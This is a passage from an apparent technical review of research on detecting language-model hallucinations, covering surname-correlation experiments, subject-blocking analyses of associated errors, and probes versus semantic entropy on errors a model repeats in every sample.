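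If the test also includes 1,000 known people whom the model answers correctly, a detector that perfectly separates known from unseen people has an AUROC of 1 on the known-versus-unseen labels. Its AUROC for finding false answers is only 0.76, because it flags the 901 correct guesses about unseen people along with the 99 false ones. At ρ = 0, where nearly all guesses are wrong, the same detector would score 0.995 on false answers. The two kinds of label therefore match less closely as the correlation gets stronger, which is where Wang and colleagues report the failure.

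No detector could beat 0.76 on this mixture, because nothing in the model indicates which of the unseen people are exceptions to the rule.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both tasks on the same models and found a large gap between them. Brzezinka asked four Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 with fabricated names, and did the same for cities, writers and musicians. A linear probe separated famous from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model.

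Yet the smallest model answered fully correctly about none of the 42 famous athletes. An athlete counted only if all five sampled answers passed, and a truncated answer could fail, but a more lenient standard raised the count only to 6. A detector that assumed answers about famous people were correct would have approved the answers about all 42.

Brzezinka got inconsistent results when trying to separate correct from false answers about the famous athletes. The best probe reached 0.93, on the largest model, which the paper calls suggestive rather than established. In another case, the probe scored below what shuffled labels can reach by chance. Forty-two athletes are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that recognizing a person is different from being right about them.

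Wang and colleagues still have a good reason for their labels. When a user asks about someone like Ivanov the chemist, the only possible warning of a false answer is that the person is unfamiliar to the model. If a strong association erases the signs of unfamiliarity, that warning is lost, and the experiments are direct evidence that this happens. They do not measure how many false answers the probe misses, because that also depends on how often the surname rule is wrong.

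### Less need to remember the individual

A higher ρ also affects answers about known people. At ρ = 0.9, the surname alone gives the right birthplace for most of them, so a model can answer correctly without having stored anything about the individual. A probe may then fail to separate the two groups because the model is guessing from the surname in both.

The information left to memorize shows how large this effect could be. With 100 equally common birthplaces and no correlation, each person's birthplace takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits to store. If the surname rule gives the right answer for a share p of people, a model that knows the rule still has to store

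H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/99)

bits per person, with p = ρ + (1 − ρ)/100.

A model that memorized as little as possible would store only the exceptions and apply the rule to everyone else. It would then process a known person who fits the rule exactly as it processes an unseen one. Even a probe that recognized every memorized exception could not distinguish the other known people from unseen people, so its AUROC for known against unseen people would be 1 − p/2.

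| ρ | Known people who fit the rule | Bits left to store per person | AUROC if the model stores only exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6.64 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 4.28 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 1.12 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

In this calculation, AUROC falls steeply even though no confident error resembles a memory. The probe works perfectly, but there are fewer and fewer memories to detect.

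After 200 readings, a real model may well have memorized the people who fit the rule too. But there is some reason to expect it to rely more on the rule and less on memorizing these people. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on the same kind of invented biographies, with no link between names and attributes, and tracked what they learned over time. The models first learned the overall statistics of each attribute. Their performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they learned facts about individuals. A surname rule is another general statistic, and a model that has learned it has less error left to reduce by memorizing individuals.

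Zucchet and colleagues also found that the models made overconfident predictions about unseen people as soon as they began to learn about individuals, so some misplaced confidence appears without any planted shortcut. That overconfidence alone doesn't prevent detection, since perplexity was an almost perfect detector in Wang and colleagues' style experiment when the correlation was absent.

Testing whether a probe can tell known people who break the surname rule from unseen people could separate the two explanations. At ρ = 0.9, about 1,000 of the 10,000 known people break the rule, and a model that answers correctly about them must have stored them individually. If the probe could still tell them from unseen people, the overall decline would come mostly from a lack of memories to detect; if it could not, the association would be hiding a real difference. Wang and colleagues' test set pools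 people who fit the rule with people who break it, so its AUROC is compatible with both explanations.

The answer matters for cases like Obama's birthplace, where a wrong answer may produce hidden states that resemble those of a recalled fact. In the surname experiments, correct and wrong answers may instead look alike because the correct ones lose the features of recalled facts.

### Planting a conflict between two associations

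The exceptions would also be the closest counterpart to the Obama case, because each of their biographies in the training data gives their true birthplace, while their surname suggests another. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) planted a conflict of this sort in *When the Wrong Key Wins* but did not test probes on it. They invented 50 pairs of people, with the two people in each pair sharing four facts and differing in a fifth. They then trained three existing models further, changing only the last four blocks of layers, on data in which one of the shared facts appeared more often with one person than with the other. A dose d, from 0 to 1, set the size of this imbalance.

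When Tong and colleagues asked the models to choose between the two people, the preference moved toward the one who had appeared with the shared fact more often, although the fact is true of both and so should not favor either. Their measure compares the log-probabilities of the two names, averaged over tokens, under two prompts that mention competing facts.

| Model | Preference at d = 0 | Preference at d = 1 | Slope |
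|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The preference rose with the dose in all three models, but the slope for Ministral-3 was about ten times that for Llama-3.2. The same imbalance in training data can evidently affect models very differently. The measure is a difference in preference, so it does not show how many answers changed from correct to false.

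Tong and colleagues show that more frequent exposure makes an association influence the answer more, even when the model has also learned the fact that should decide the question. Wang and colleagues show that a stronger association makes unseen people harder to distinguish from known ones. Neither set of experiments tests whether a probe can recognize a false answer when the model has also learned the correct one.

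## Interventions that show which errors draw on learned associations

Language models also make association errors that no experimenter planted. Cheang and colleagues studied such errors in two existing models. They had no record of which associations the models had learned from the training text, so they intervened in the models' computation and measured how much each answer depended on the person named in the question. Their method builds on an account of how a model recalls a fact.

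### Recall in three steps

Cheang and colleagues describe recall in three steps. For the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model's early layers add many attributes of the person to the name's hidden state. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, "of", where the model produces its next word. The upper layers then extract the requested attribute, "Honolulu".

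The account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied two older models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. For each model, the researchers took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and disabled parts of the computation to see what each part contributed.

To examine the enrichment step, the researchers converted the hidden state at the last token of each name into a ranking of words. In GPT-2's late layers, the top-ranked words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Besides attention, each layer of these models has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Disabling the feed-forward parts of ten consecutive early layers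 cut the share of related words by about 88%, while disabling attention cut it by less than 30%. Most of the enrichment therefore comes from information stored in the early feed-forward layers.

Geva and colleagues then used attention knockout, which sets the attention from one token to another to zero. They blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information can also pass between tokens before any single blocked layer. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which states the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

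Their experiments also locate much of the extraction in attention. For 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last token had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31% for feed-forward updates. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's hidden state, so this step selects one attribute from many. Cheang and colleagues suggest that a false answer such as "Chicago" is extracted the same way, because the enriched hidden state for Obama also contains that city.

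The enrichment step may work differently in other models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, added noise to the subject of a prompt and restored one component at a time to see which brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model, the early feed-forward layers mattered most, as Geva and colleagues had found. In a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. Disabling those attention layers one at a time had little effect, which Choe and colleagues attributed to the weakness of that test. Disabling five layers at a time again pointed to attention.

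These models differ in how they build up information about the subject. In all of them, though, only attention can carry that information to the last token, so blocking attention is still a sensible way to measure how much an answer depends on the subject.

### Sorting errors by blocking the subject

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote a prompt template for each relation, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 each completed 12,293 prompts, always choosing the most probable next token.

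For each false answer, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens, ran the prompt again, and compared the model's probabilities for the next token with the original ones. A large change means the answer depended on the subject, while little change means the model would have given much the same answer about anyone.

They measured the change by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

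JS(P, Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ p·log₂(p/m)

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For example, suppose there are 100 possible first names for a father, and the model gives each a probability of 1% when it cannot attend to the subject. If it gives one name 90% when it can attend to the subject, and splits the rest evenly among the other names, the divergence is 0.72. If it gives that name only 20%, the divergence is 0.08.

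The threshold is the average divergence for the model's correct answers, which Cheang and colleagues call factual associations. A false answer whose divergence is above the threshold is an associated hallucination, and one whose divergence is below it is an unassociated hallucination.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
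| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

LLaMA answered only 29% of the questions correctly, and 16% of its errors were associated, a share that depends on the threshold. Because the threshold is an average, many correct answers fall below it, and some unassociated errors may depend on the subject as much as those correct answers do. The unassociated group therefore probably includes some errors that are not pure guesses.

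The four relations also limit which associations the study can cover. Cheang and colleagues left out questions about places because a city, a state and a country can all be correct answers, so the Obama example is only an illustration and does not come from their data. They also left out relations such as country of citizenship, where a model can often guess the answer from the form of a name, as when it calls Ivanov Russian. An associated error in this study would be more like naming a politician's famous grandfather as the father.

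A surname could still influence some of the errors. For an unknown person called Ivanov, blocking the name might change the likely first names for the father from Russian to English. The divergence could then exceed the threshold even though the model has stored nothing about this person. Data on the subjects' popularity give some indication of how often this happens, which affects how to interpret the associated group.

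### Associated errors are mostly about popular subjects

Cheang and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each subject appeared in the training text, and divided the subjects into three popularity levels. The table gives LLaMA's results for the lowest and highest levels. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Subject popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of errors |
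|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Associated errors are very rare for obscure subjects. If the form of a name alone could often push an error over the threshold, these errors would be common for obscure subjects too, so most of them probably draw on something the model has stored about the person.

Cheang and colleagues argue that associated errors may make up a substantial part of the errors users encounter, because people often ask about well-known subjects. Unassociated errors are still more than twice as common for the most popular subjects, but associated errors make up a larger share of the errors that a detector misses. Suppose a detector catches 67% of unassociated errors and 17% of associated ones, the rates calculated earlier for a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 answers about popular subjects, it would miss about 112 unassociated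 errors and 116 associated ones. This assumes that the detector works as well on popular subjects as on the whole test set, which may be optimistic for unassociated errors.

### Measurements inside the model

Cheang and colleagues compared the three groups of answers at each step of recall and report similar patterns for LLaMA and Mistral. The figures below are for LLaMA.

In the early layers, which process the subject's name, the measure is the norm, or length, of the name's hidden states. The average norm for associated errors was almost the same as for correct answers at every layer, while the norm for unassociated errors was smaller, falling to about 95% of the norm for correct answers in layers 10 to 15. Earlier research had found larger norms for names that appear more often in training, so the norm probably reflects how familiar the person is. If so, a false answer about a famous person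 would have about the same norm as a correct one.

Cheang and colleagues measured how much attention to the subject adds to the last token's hidden state in the middle layers. For every subject token and attention head, they multiplied the attention weight by the information the head transfers, then added the results and took the norm of the sum. The norm was large for both correct answers and associated errors, and consistently smaller for unassociated errors. This contradicts a 2024 proposal by Yüksekgönül and colleagues to treat strong attention to the subject as a sign that an answer is correct.

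For the last token, the measure is the cosine similarity between hidden states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers, similarity within each group averaged about 0.9, because the prompts share most of their wording. By layer 25 of 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Less information about the subject reaches the last token in unassociated errors, so their hidden states keep more of what the prompts have in common. Similarly, the next-token probabilities are concentrated on a few options for correct answers and associated errors, but spread over many for unassociated errors.

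Two groups can each be widely spread and still lie in different places, so Cheang and colleagues also measured how well the groups separate. They used the silhouette coefficient, which for a single hidden state is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to others in its own group and b is its average distance to those in the other group. The average of s is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for two that overlap. It was 0.397 for unassociated errors against correct answers, and 0.002 for associated errors against correct answers. A second measure of separation, the Davies–Bouldin index, agreed.

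A silhouette coefficient of 0.002 shows that associated errors do not form a visible cluster of their own, but a linear probe might still detect them. LLaMA-3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries. Suppose two groups vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every entry, and their averages differ by 4 in a single entry. The typical distance is then about 90.5 within a group and 90.6 between groups, so the silhouette coefficient is only 0.001. Yet a probe that uses only that entry has an AUROC of 0.998. Real hidden states are much less regular, but the example shows that a silhouette coefficient near zero is weak evidence about what a probe can detect, and the probe scores are better evidence.

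### Probe scores on the two kinds of error

The study trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers. The false answers were all associated errors in one setting and all unassociated errors in another. Each test was repeated with five random splits of the data, and the table gives the average AUROC for LLaMA. The table also includes a separate test of agreement between five sampled answers, which used 200 questions from each group.

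| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every detector did much worse on associated errors. For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. The paper's main table and appendix agree on the last-token probe and on all the LLaMA results, but they disagree on Mistral's scores for the subject probe and for popularity, so those scores are not reliable.

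The subject's popularity helps explain why unassociated errors are easy to detect. A detector that used only Wikipedia page views reached an AUROC of 0.87, and the best probe was only slightly better, at 0.93. Much of the probe's success could come from recognizing that a person is obscure, rather than from detecting anything about the particular answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which measures how familiar a name is to a model from its hidden states, cites Cheang and colleagues' result as consistent with its claim that such signals reflect familiarity and not truth. Testing the probe only on popular subjects would show how much it detects beyond familiarity. Such a test would include plenty of errors, since 34% of LLaMA's answers about the most popular subjects were unassociated errors.

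Probes trained on both kinds of error still detected unassociated errors better than associated ones, despite the drop in AUROC described earlier. Part of that drop may come from having fewer unassociated examples to learn from, because the mixed training set still had only 1,000 false answers and each associated error replaced an unassociated one. The two kinds of error also respond differently to refusal tuning, which a later section covers.

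### What the sorting method builds into the result

The sorting method labels errors as associated when they depend strongly on the subject. Correct answers also depend strongly on the subject, so the two groups should look alike in measurements of that dependence. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results, but point to matching results from two interventions they did not use for sorting. One corrupted the hidden states of the subject's name, and the other corrupted those of the last token. Both changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors.

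Blocking attention from the name to later tokens and corrupting the name's hidden states are not fully independent interventions, because the corruption can affect the answer only by changing what attention carries to those tokens. If blocking that attention changes an answer a lot, corrupting the information it carries will usually change the answer too.

The last-token test does not depend on attention in this way, but the model's confidence may affect it. In the example with 100 first names, the divergence was 0.72 when the model gave one name a 90% probability and 0.08 when it gave one name 20%, so the method tends to place confident errors in the associated group. Corrupting the last token can also shift a concentrated distribution further than a spread-out one, so a larger effect on associated errors could result partly from how the study chose those errors.

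The same selection helps explain why token probability scored only 0.49 on associated errors. It puts the confident errors in this group, so a detector that relies on confidence has little information to identify them.

The data on norms and popularity are more independent, because neither was used in the sorting. The associated errors were concentrated among well-known people, which supports the claim that these errors draw on stored knowledge about them. This does not settle whether the hidden states also contain information about truth.

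Sorting errors by a criterion outside the model's internal computation would avoid much of the circularity. The next section covers studies that do this by checking whether the model repeats an error in every sample.

### How far the evidence supports "mainly recall"

Cheang, Chan and colleagues first published this work in October 2025 as *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*. They concluded that models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states" and that associated errors leave "no internal cues" to distinguish them from correct answers. In the July 2026 version, published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they turned the title into a question, wrote that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, and changed "no internal cues" to "limited internal cues".

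The group sizes and the last-token probe's scores are the same in both versions, so the softer wording is a better interpretation of much the same evidence. An AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72 across the five splits) is weak but clearly above chance, so associated errors leave some trace in the hidden state.

However, a probe that picks up that trace might be detecting how much an answer depends on the subject, rather than whether it is true. Every associated error has a divergence above the average for correct answers, so as a group these errors depend on the subject more than correct answers do. The sorting method created this difference, and pairing each associated error with a correct answer of similar divergence would remove it.

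The type of question might also raise the probe's score. The last token's hidden state surely encodes whether the prompt asks for a father or a birth date, and the test sets are not described as balanced across the four relations. If 40% of the correct answers but only 20% of the associated errors were birth dates, a probe that only recognized birth-date questions would score 0.60. Testing each relation separately would rule this out.

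The 0.69 score may also underestimate what a probe can find, because the last-token probe used only the model's last layer. Searching for the best layer and token, as Orgad and colleagues did, might raise the score on associated errors. It is unclear by how much, because their study did not separate these errors from others.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* used attention knockout to study the probe's verdicts instead of the model's answers. It blocked attention from the key words of the question, such as the subject, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. The study calls the verdicts that changed "question-anchored" and those that did not "answer-anchored". Blocking attention from randomly chosen words of the question had almost no effect.

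Question-anchored verdicts were more common for popular subjects and for questions that the model answered correctly. For obscure subjects, the probe more often relied on the answer's words alone, and removing the question hardly changed its verdict. This suggests that the probe doesn't measure only how much information about the subject reaches the answer.

The study also replaced the subject of correctly answered questions with one from another question, leaving the answer unchanged. Question-anchored verdicts flipped much more often than answer-anchored ones, and more often than when the study replaced random words. In question-anchored cases, the probe evidently responds to whether the answer fits the particular subject, which is more specific than whether the model is recalling something. But a probe that measured only how strongly the answer is associated with the subject would also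 flip when another name replaced Obama's, and it would still accept "Chicago" as his birthplace.

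## Errors that the model repeats in every sample

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by a measurement inside the model, so part of their result followed from how they sorted. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sorted errors by what the model outputs. They took each model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token. Whenever that answer was wrong, they sampled fifteen more at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

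Tan and colleagues give the example of a question about the lightest of the widely used structural metals. The right answer is magnesium, but the model answers aluminum every time. To compare the meanings of answers, they used a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, and counted two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. They used Llama-3.1-70b to check whether the greedy answer matched the reference answer. In a manual review of 300 of these checks, a human disagreed with only one.

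The temperature affects which errors count as self-consistent. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares the probability of each possible token and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favors the most likely option. Suppose a model gives one one-word answer a probability of 80% and another 20%. At this temperature, it produces the more likely answer 94% of the time, and all fifteen samples agree about 40% of the time. Some self-consistent errors may therefore occur even though the model gives another answer substantial probability.

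Errors from 80–20 splits are probably a minority, however. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of samples, the count of self-consistent errors fell steeply at first, then began to level off after about ten. If many of the errors came from such splits, the count would keep falling noticeably between ten and fifteen samples.

### How common repeated errors are

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models. The table gives their results for TriviaQA, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

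| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
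| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The paper describes self-consistent errors as stable or slightly increasing with model size, while inconsistent errors become much rarer. Its results on SciQ, a set of science questions, fit that description. On TriviaQA, the number of self-consistent errors rises sharply from the smallest models to those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then falls somewhat. The self-consistent share of errors rises with each increase in model size in both families.

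The early rise may come partly from larger models being more consistent in general. A very small model seldom gives the same answer sixteen times, whether right or wrong. Larger models repeat a single wrong answer to some questions that smaller models get wrong in several ways. All nine models date from 2024, so it is unclear whether the number stays level in the much stronger systems released since.

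Estimates from other studies vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, were identical in all ten runs. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of hallucinated answers whose samples all had the same meaning ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Identical wording is a stricter requirement than identical meaning, and the tasks differ, so no single figure describes how common these errors are.

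### Why agreement between samples fails

Semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, when all the samples have the same meaning. A detector that uses semantic entropy therefore rates a self-consistent error as at least as trustworthy as any correct answer.

This also puts a ceiling on the AUROC, in which a tie counts as half. Suppose every error in a test set has zero entropy, and so does a share q of the correct answers. A random error then ties with a random correct answer with probability q and has a lower suspicion score the rest of the time, so

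AUROC = q/2

This score is at most 0.5, and it falls below 0.5 if the model varies any of its correct answers. In Tan and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. Two of the scores on self-consistent errors are slightly above 0.5, which would be impossible if all those errors had an entropy of exactly zero. The entropy calculation used ten samples, while the sorting used fifteen. If the ten were new samples, the model could have varied its answers to a few questions where its errors had been sorted as self-consistent.

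*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* acknowledges this limit by restricting its claims to "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It treats consistent errors learned from mistaken training data as a separate problem. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, handles cases where the entropy is zero by comparing the model's explanations for its answers instead of the answers themselves.

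Semantic entropy also performs poorly on questions about common misconceptions, even without sorting by agreement. On TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often answer wrongly, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples, and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The wrong answers varied slightly more than the correct ones on average, but not enough to separate them reliably.

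Token probabilities can retain some information when the samples agree, as the 80–20 example suggests. *From Tokens to Semantics* used token probabilities to measure uncertainty in answers whose samples all had the same meaning, and found a higher median for hallucinations than for other answers on six of seven datasets. The two groups can still overlap heavily, and in Tan and colleagues' tests token probability scored only 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors.

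### Probe scores on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they built one set in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which all were inconsistent. The two sets had the same numbers of wrong and correct answers, and each had its own probe. Self-consistent errors are rarer in ordinary training data, and this design removes the disadvantage that would cause. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models and two datasets.

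| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, in-domain | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, out-of-domain | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |

The in-domain probes averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on self-consistent errors and 0.91 on inconsistent ones. By the normal-curve conversion used earlier, a probe with these scores that flags 5% of correct answers would catch about 34% of self-consistent errors and about 60% of inconsistent ones.

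The out-of-domain probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. On average, their scores were about 0.06 lower than the in-domain probes' on self-consistent errors, but only 0.02 lower on inconsistent ones. The in-domain probes therefore seem to recognize self-consistent errors partly from information specific to trivia or to science questions. For Mistral and Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ, however, the out-of-domain probes did about as well as the in-domain ones.

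Each probe was a small nonlinear feed-forward network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It read the last token's hidden state at whichever layer worked best on validation data. Such a network can draw curved boundaries between correct and false answers, so the drop on self-consistent errors can't be due only to linear probes being limited to flat boundaries. The study did not train linear probes on the same data, so it does not show whether they would do worse.

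Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own hidden states may not contain enough information to detect these errors, and they later added a probe on a second model. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they tried only one kind of probe on one token. But these probes did much better than semantic entropy on the same errors, so hidden states contain useful information that agreement between samples does not reveal.

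### The correct answers used for comparison

An AUROC depends as much on the correct answers in the test set as on the false ones. Tan and colleagues resampled only the wrong answers, to sort them. They did not filter the correct answers for consistency, so some of these would presumably change from one sample to the next. This affects their two comparisons differently.

A probe can catch many inconsistent errors by detecting uncertainty, since the wrong answers all vary between samples and most of the correct ones probably don't. Uncertainty no longer separates wrong answers from correct ones when the errors are self-consistent. Part of the 0.10 gap between the two averages may therefore measure how much the probes gain from uncertainty on inconsistent errors. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden states carry less information about falsehood when the model repeats an error.

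A probe trained on the self-consistent set could learn to treat certainty as a sign of error, because all the errors in that set are unanimous but some of the correct answers are not. For Mistral on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.36, so a detector that flagged low entropy would score 0.64 without any information about truth. In ordinary use, such a detector would flag the answers the model gives most consistently, most of which may be correct. The out-of-domain test doesn't rule out that the probes learned this cue, because both datasets have the same imbalance. The probes' scores of 0.75 to 0.86 could therefore be somewhat too high.

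### Financial questions with unanimous answers

*Confidently Wrong* (Richard Zhe Wang, 2026) makes the comparison that avoids this problem. Wang gave three models excerpts from company filings and asked questions that require a calculation, such as the change in a figure between two years. The models reasoned step by step before giving a number. The main dataset, FinQA, has about 6,100 usable questions, and the easier TAT-QA has 1,138.

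For each wrong answer and a random subset of the correct ones, the model answered the question eight more times at a temperature of 0.7. An answer counts as confident if all eight match the original. Richard Wang then tested how well detectors separate confident wrong answers from confident correct ones. Agreement is 8 out of 8 in both groups, so agreement alone scores exactly 0.5, and a probe can't improve its score by using the reversed cue.

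The confident errors made up 19% of all FinQA answers for Qwen3-8B, 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. By these counts, about 62% of Qwen's errors were unanimous, compared with only 13% of Llama's. The two models are similar in size, so how consistently a model repeats an error can depend heavily on its training.

The main probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state averaged over the answer's tokens, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. A second probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything. Both were trained on unanimous and varying answers together, as a developer would normally train a probe. The output signals are token probabilities and P(True), and the table gives the best one for each model.

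| Dataset and model | Confident wrong answers | Best output signal | Probe before generation | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 861 | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 74 | 0.629 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
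| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 0.593 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

On FinQA, the output signals fall toward chance, while the answer probe scores 0.13 to 0.15 higher. On TAT-QA, each model gives only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers, and for two of the three models the 95% interval for the probe's lead includes zero. Richard Wang does not consider the probe's advantage on TAT-QA established.

The FinQA probes also did about as well on unanimous answers as on answers that varied between samples. On the varied answers, they scored 0.72 for Qwen, 0.73 for Llama and 0.72 for Gemma, so two of the three did slightly better on the unanimous ones. This supports the suspicion that much of the gap in Tan and colleagues' results comes from the uncertainty cue. But the FinQA models were given the relevant figures, whereas TriviaQA and SciQ test what a model remembers, and hidden states may contain less evidence of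 an error when the model's memory itself is wrong.

### What the early probe can detect

The probe that reads the prompt scored 0.70 to 0.73 on FinQA. Probing after the answer instead raised the score by only about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and almost nothing for Llama. Since the model has not yet worked through the calculation when the first probe is applied, most of the signal is probably a prediction that the question is difficult, perhaps because the table is confusing or the calculation has several steps. Predicting difficulty is useful, but it differs from recognizing that a particular answer is false.

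Simple features of the text also contribute to probes' scores. Richard Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about finance or language, and the probe still reached 0.625. He therefore uses about 0.63 as the baseline instead of 0.5, which makes a score of 0.70 a modest gain. Tan and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of their probes' scores comes from similar features.

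The financial probes also transferred poorly. Training them on one dataset and testing them on the other lowered their scores by 0.07 to 0.16, which usually left them scoring below the output signals. A firm that wanted to use such a probe on a new kind of question would have to label new examples and retrain it.

### How many errors a reviewer would find

Richard Wang used the probe scores to calculate how many errors a human reviewer would find by checking the most suspicious answers first. About 23% of Qwen's unanimous FinQA answers are wrong. If the reviewer checks the top 5% by probe score, 79% of the checked answers are wrong, but the reviewer finds only 17% of all the errors. Checking the top 30% finds 60% of the errors, and 45% of the checked answers are wrong. For 1,000 unanimous answers, the reviewer would read 300 and miss more than 90 of about 230 errors.

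In practice, nobody would know which answers are unanimous without generating the extra samples. Richard Wang therefore also ranked all the FinQA answers together and assumed that a reviewer could check 20% of them. The next table gives the share of all confident errors that this check would find. Checking at random would find 20%.

| Ranking by | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
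| P(True) | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| All output signals combined | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| Probe before generation | 38% | 30% | 34% |
| Probe on the answer | 40% | 26% | 33% |

For Llama, ranking answers by P(True) found fewer confident errors than random checking would. Most of Llama's errors are visibly uncertain, so the reviewer spends the available time on those, and the confident errors stay at the bottom of the list. The probes found more confident errors than the output signals did for all three models, but at least 60% of the confident errors still went unchecked.

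### Causes of repetition other than a shortcut

A repeated error can have causes other than a shortcut association. Tan and colleagues found web pages that call aluminum the lightest structural metal, so the model may have learned the false answer directly. A shortcut, such as guessing a country from a surname, differs because it usually gives the right answer. In another of their examples, the model is asked which moon appears when the earth is between the moon and the sun, and it consistently answers "a new moon" instead of a full one. This error could come from an association between two closely related terms, but one example can't establish that.

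Tan and colleagues say they cannot determine the causes of these errors without access to the full training data. They suggest that the causes may include misconceptions in that data and biases introduced by later supervised training. Their design can therefore measure how well detectors work on repeated errors, but showing that an association caused the failure requires experiments that control the training data, such as those with planted surnames.

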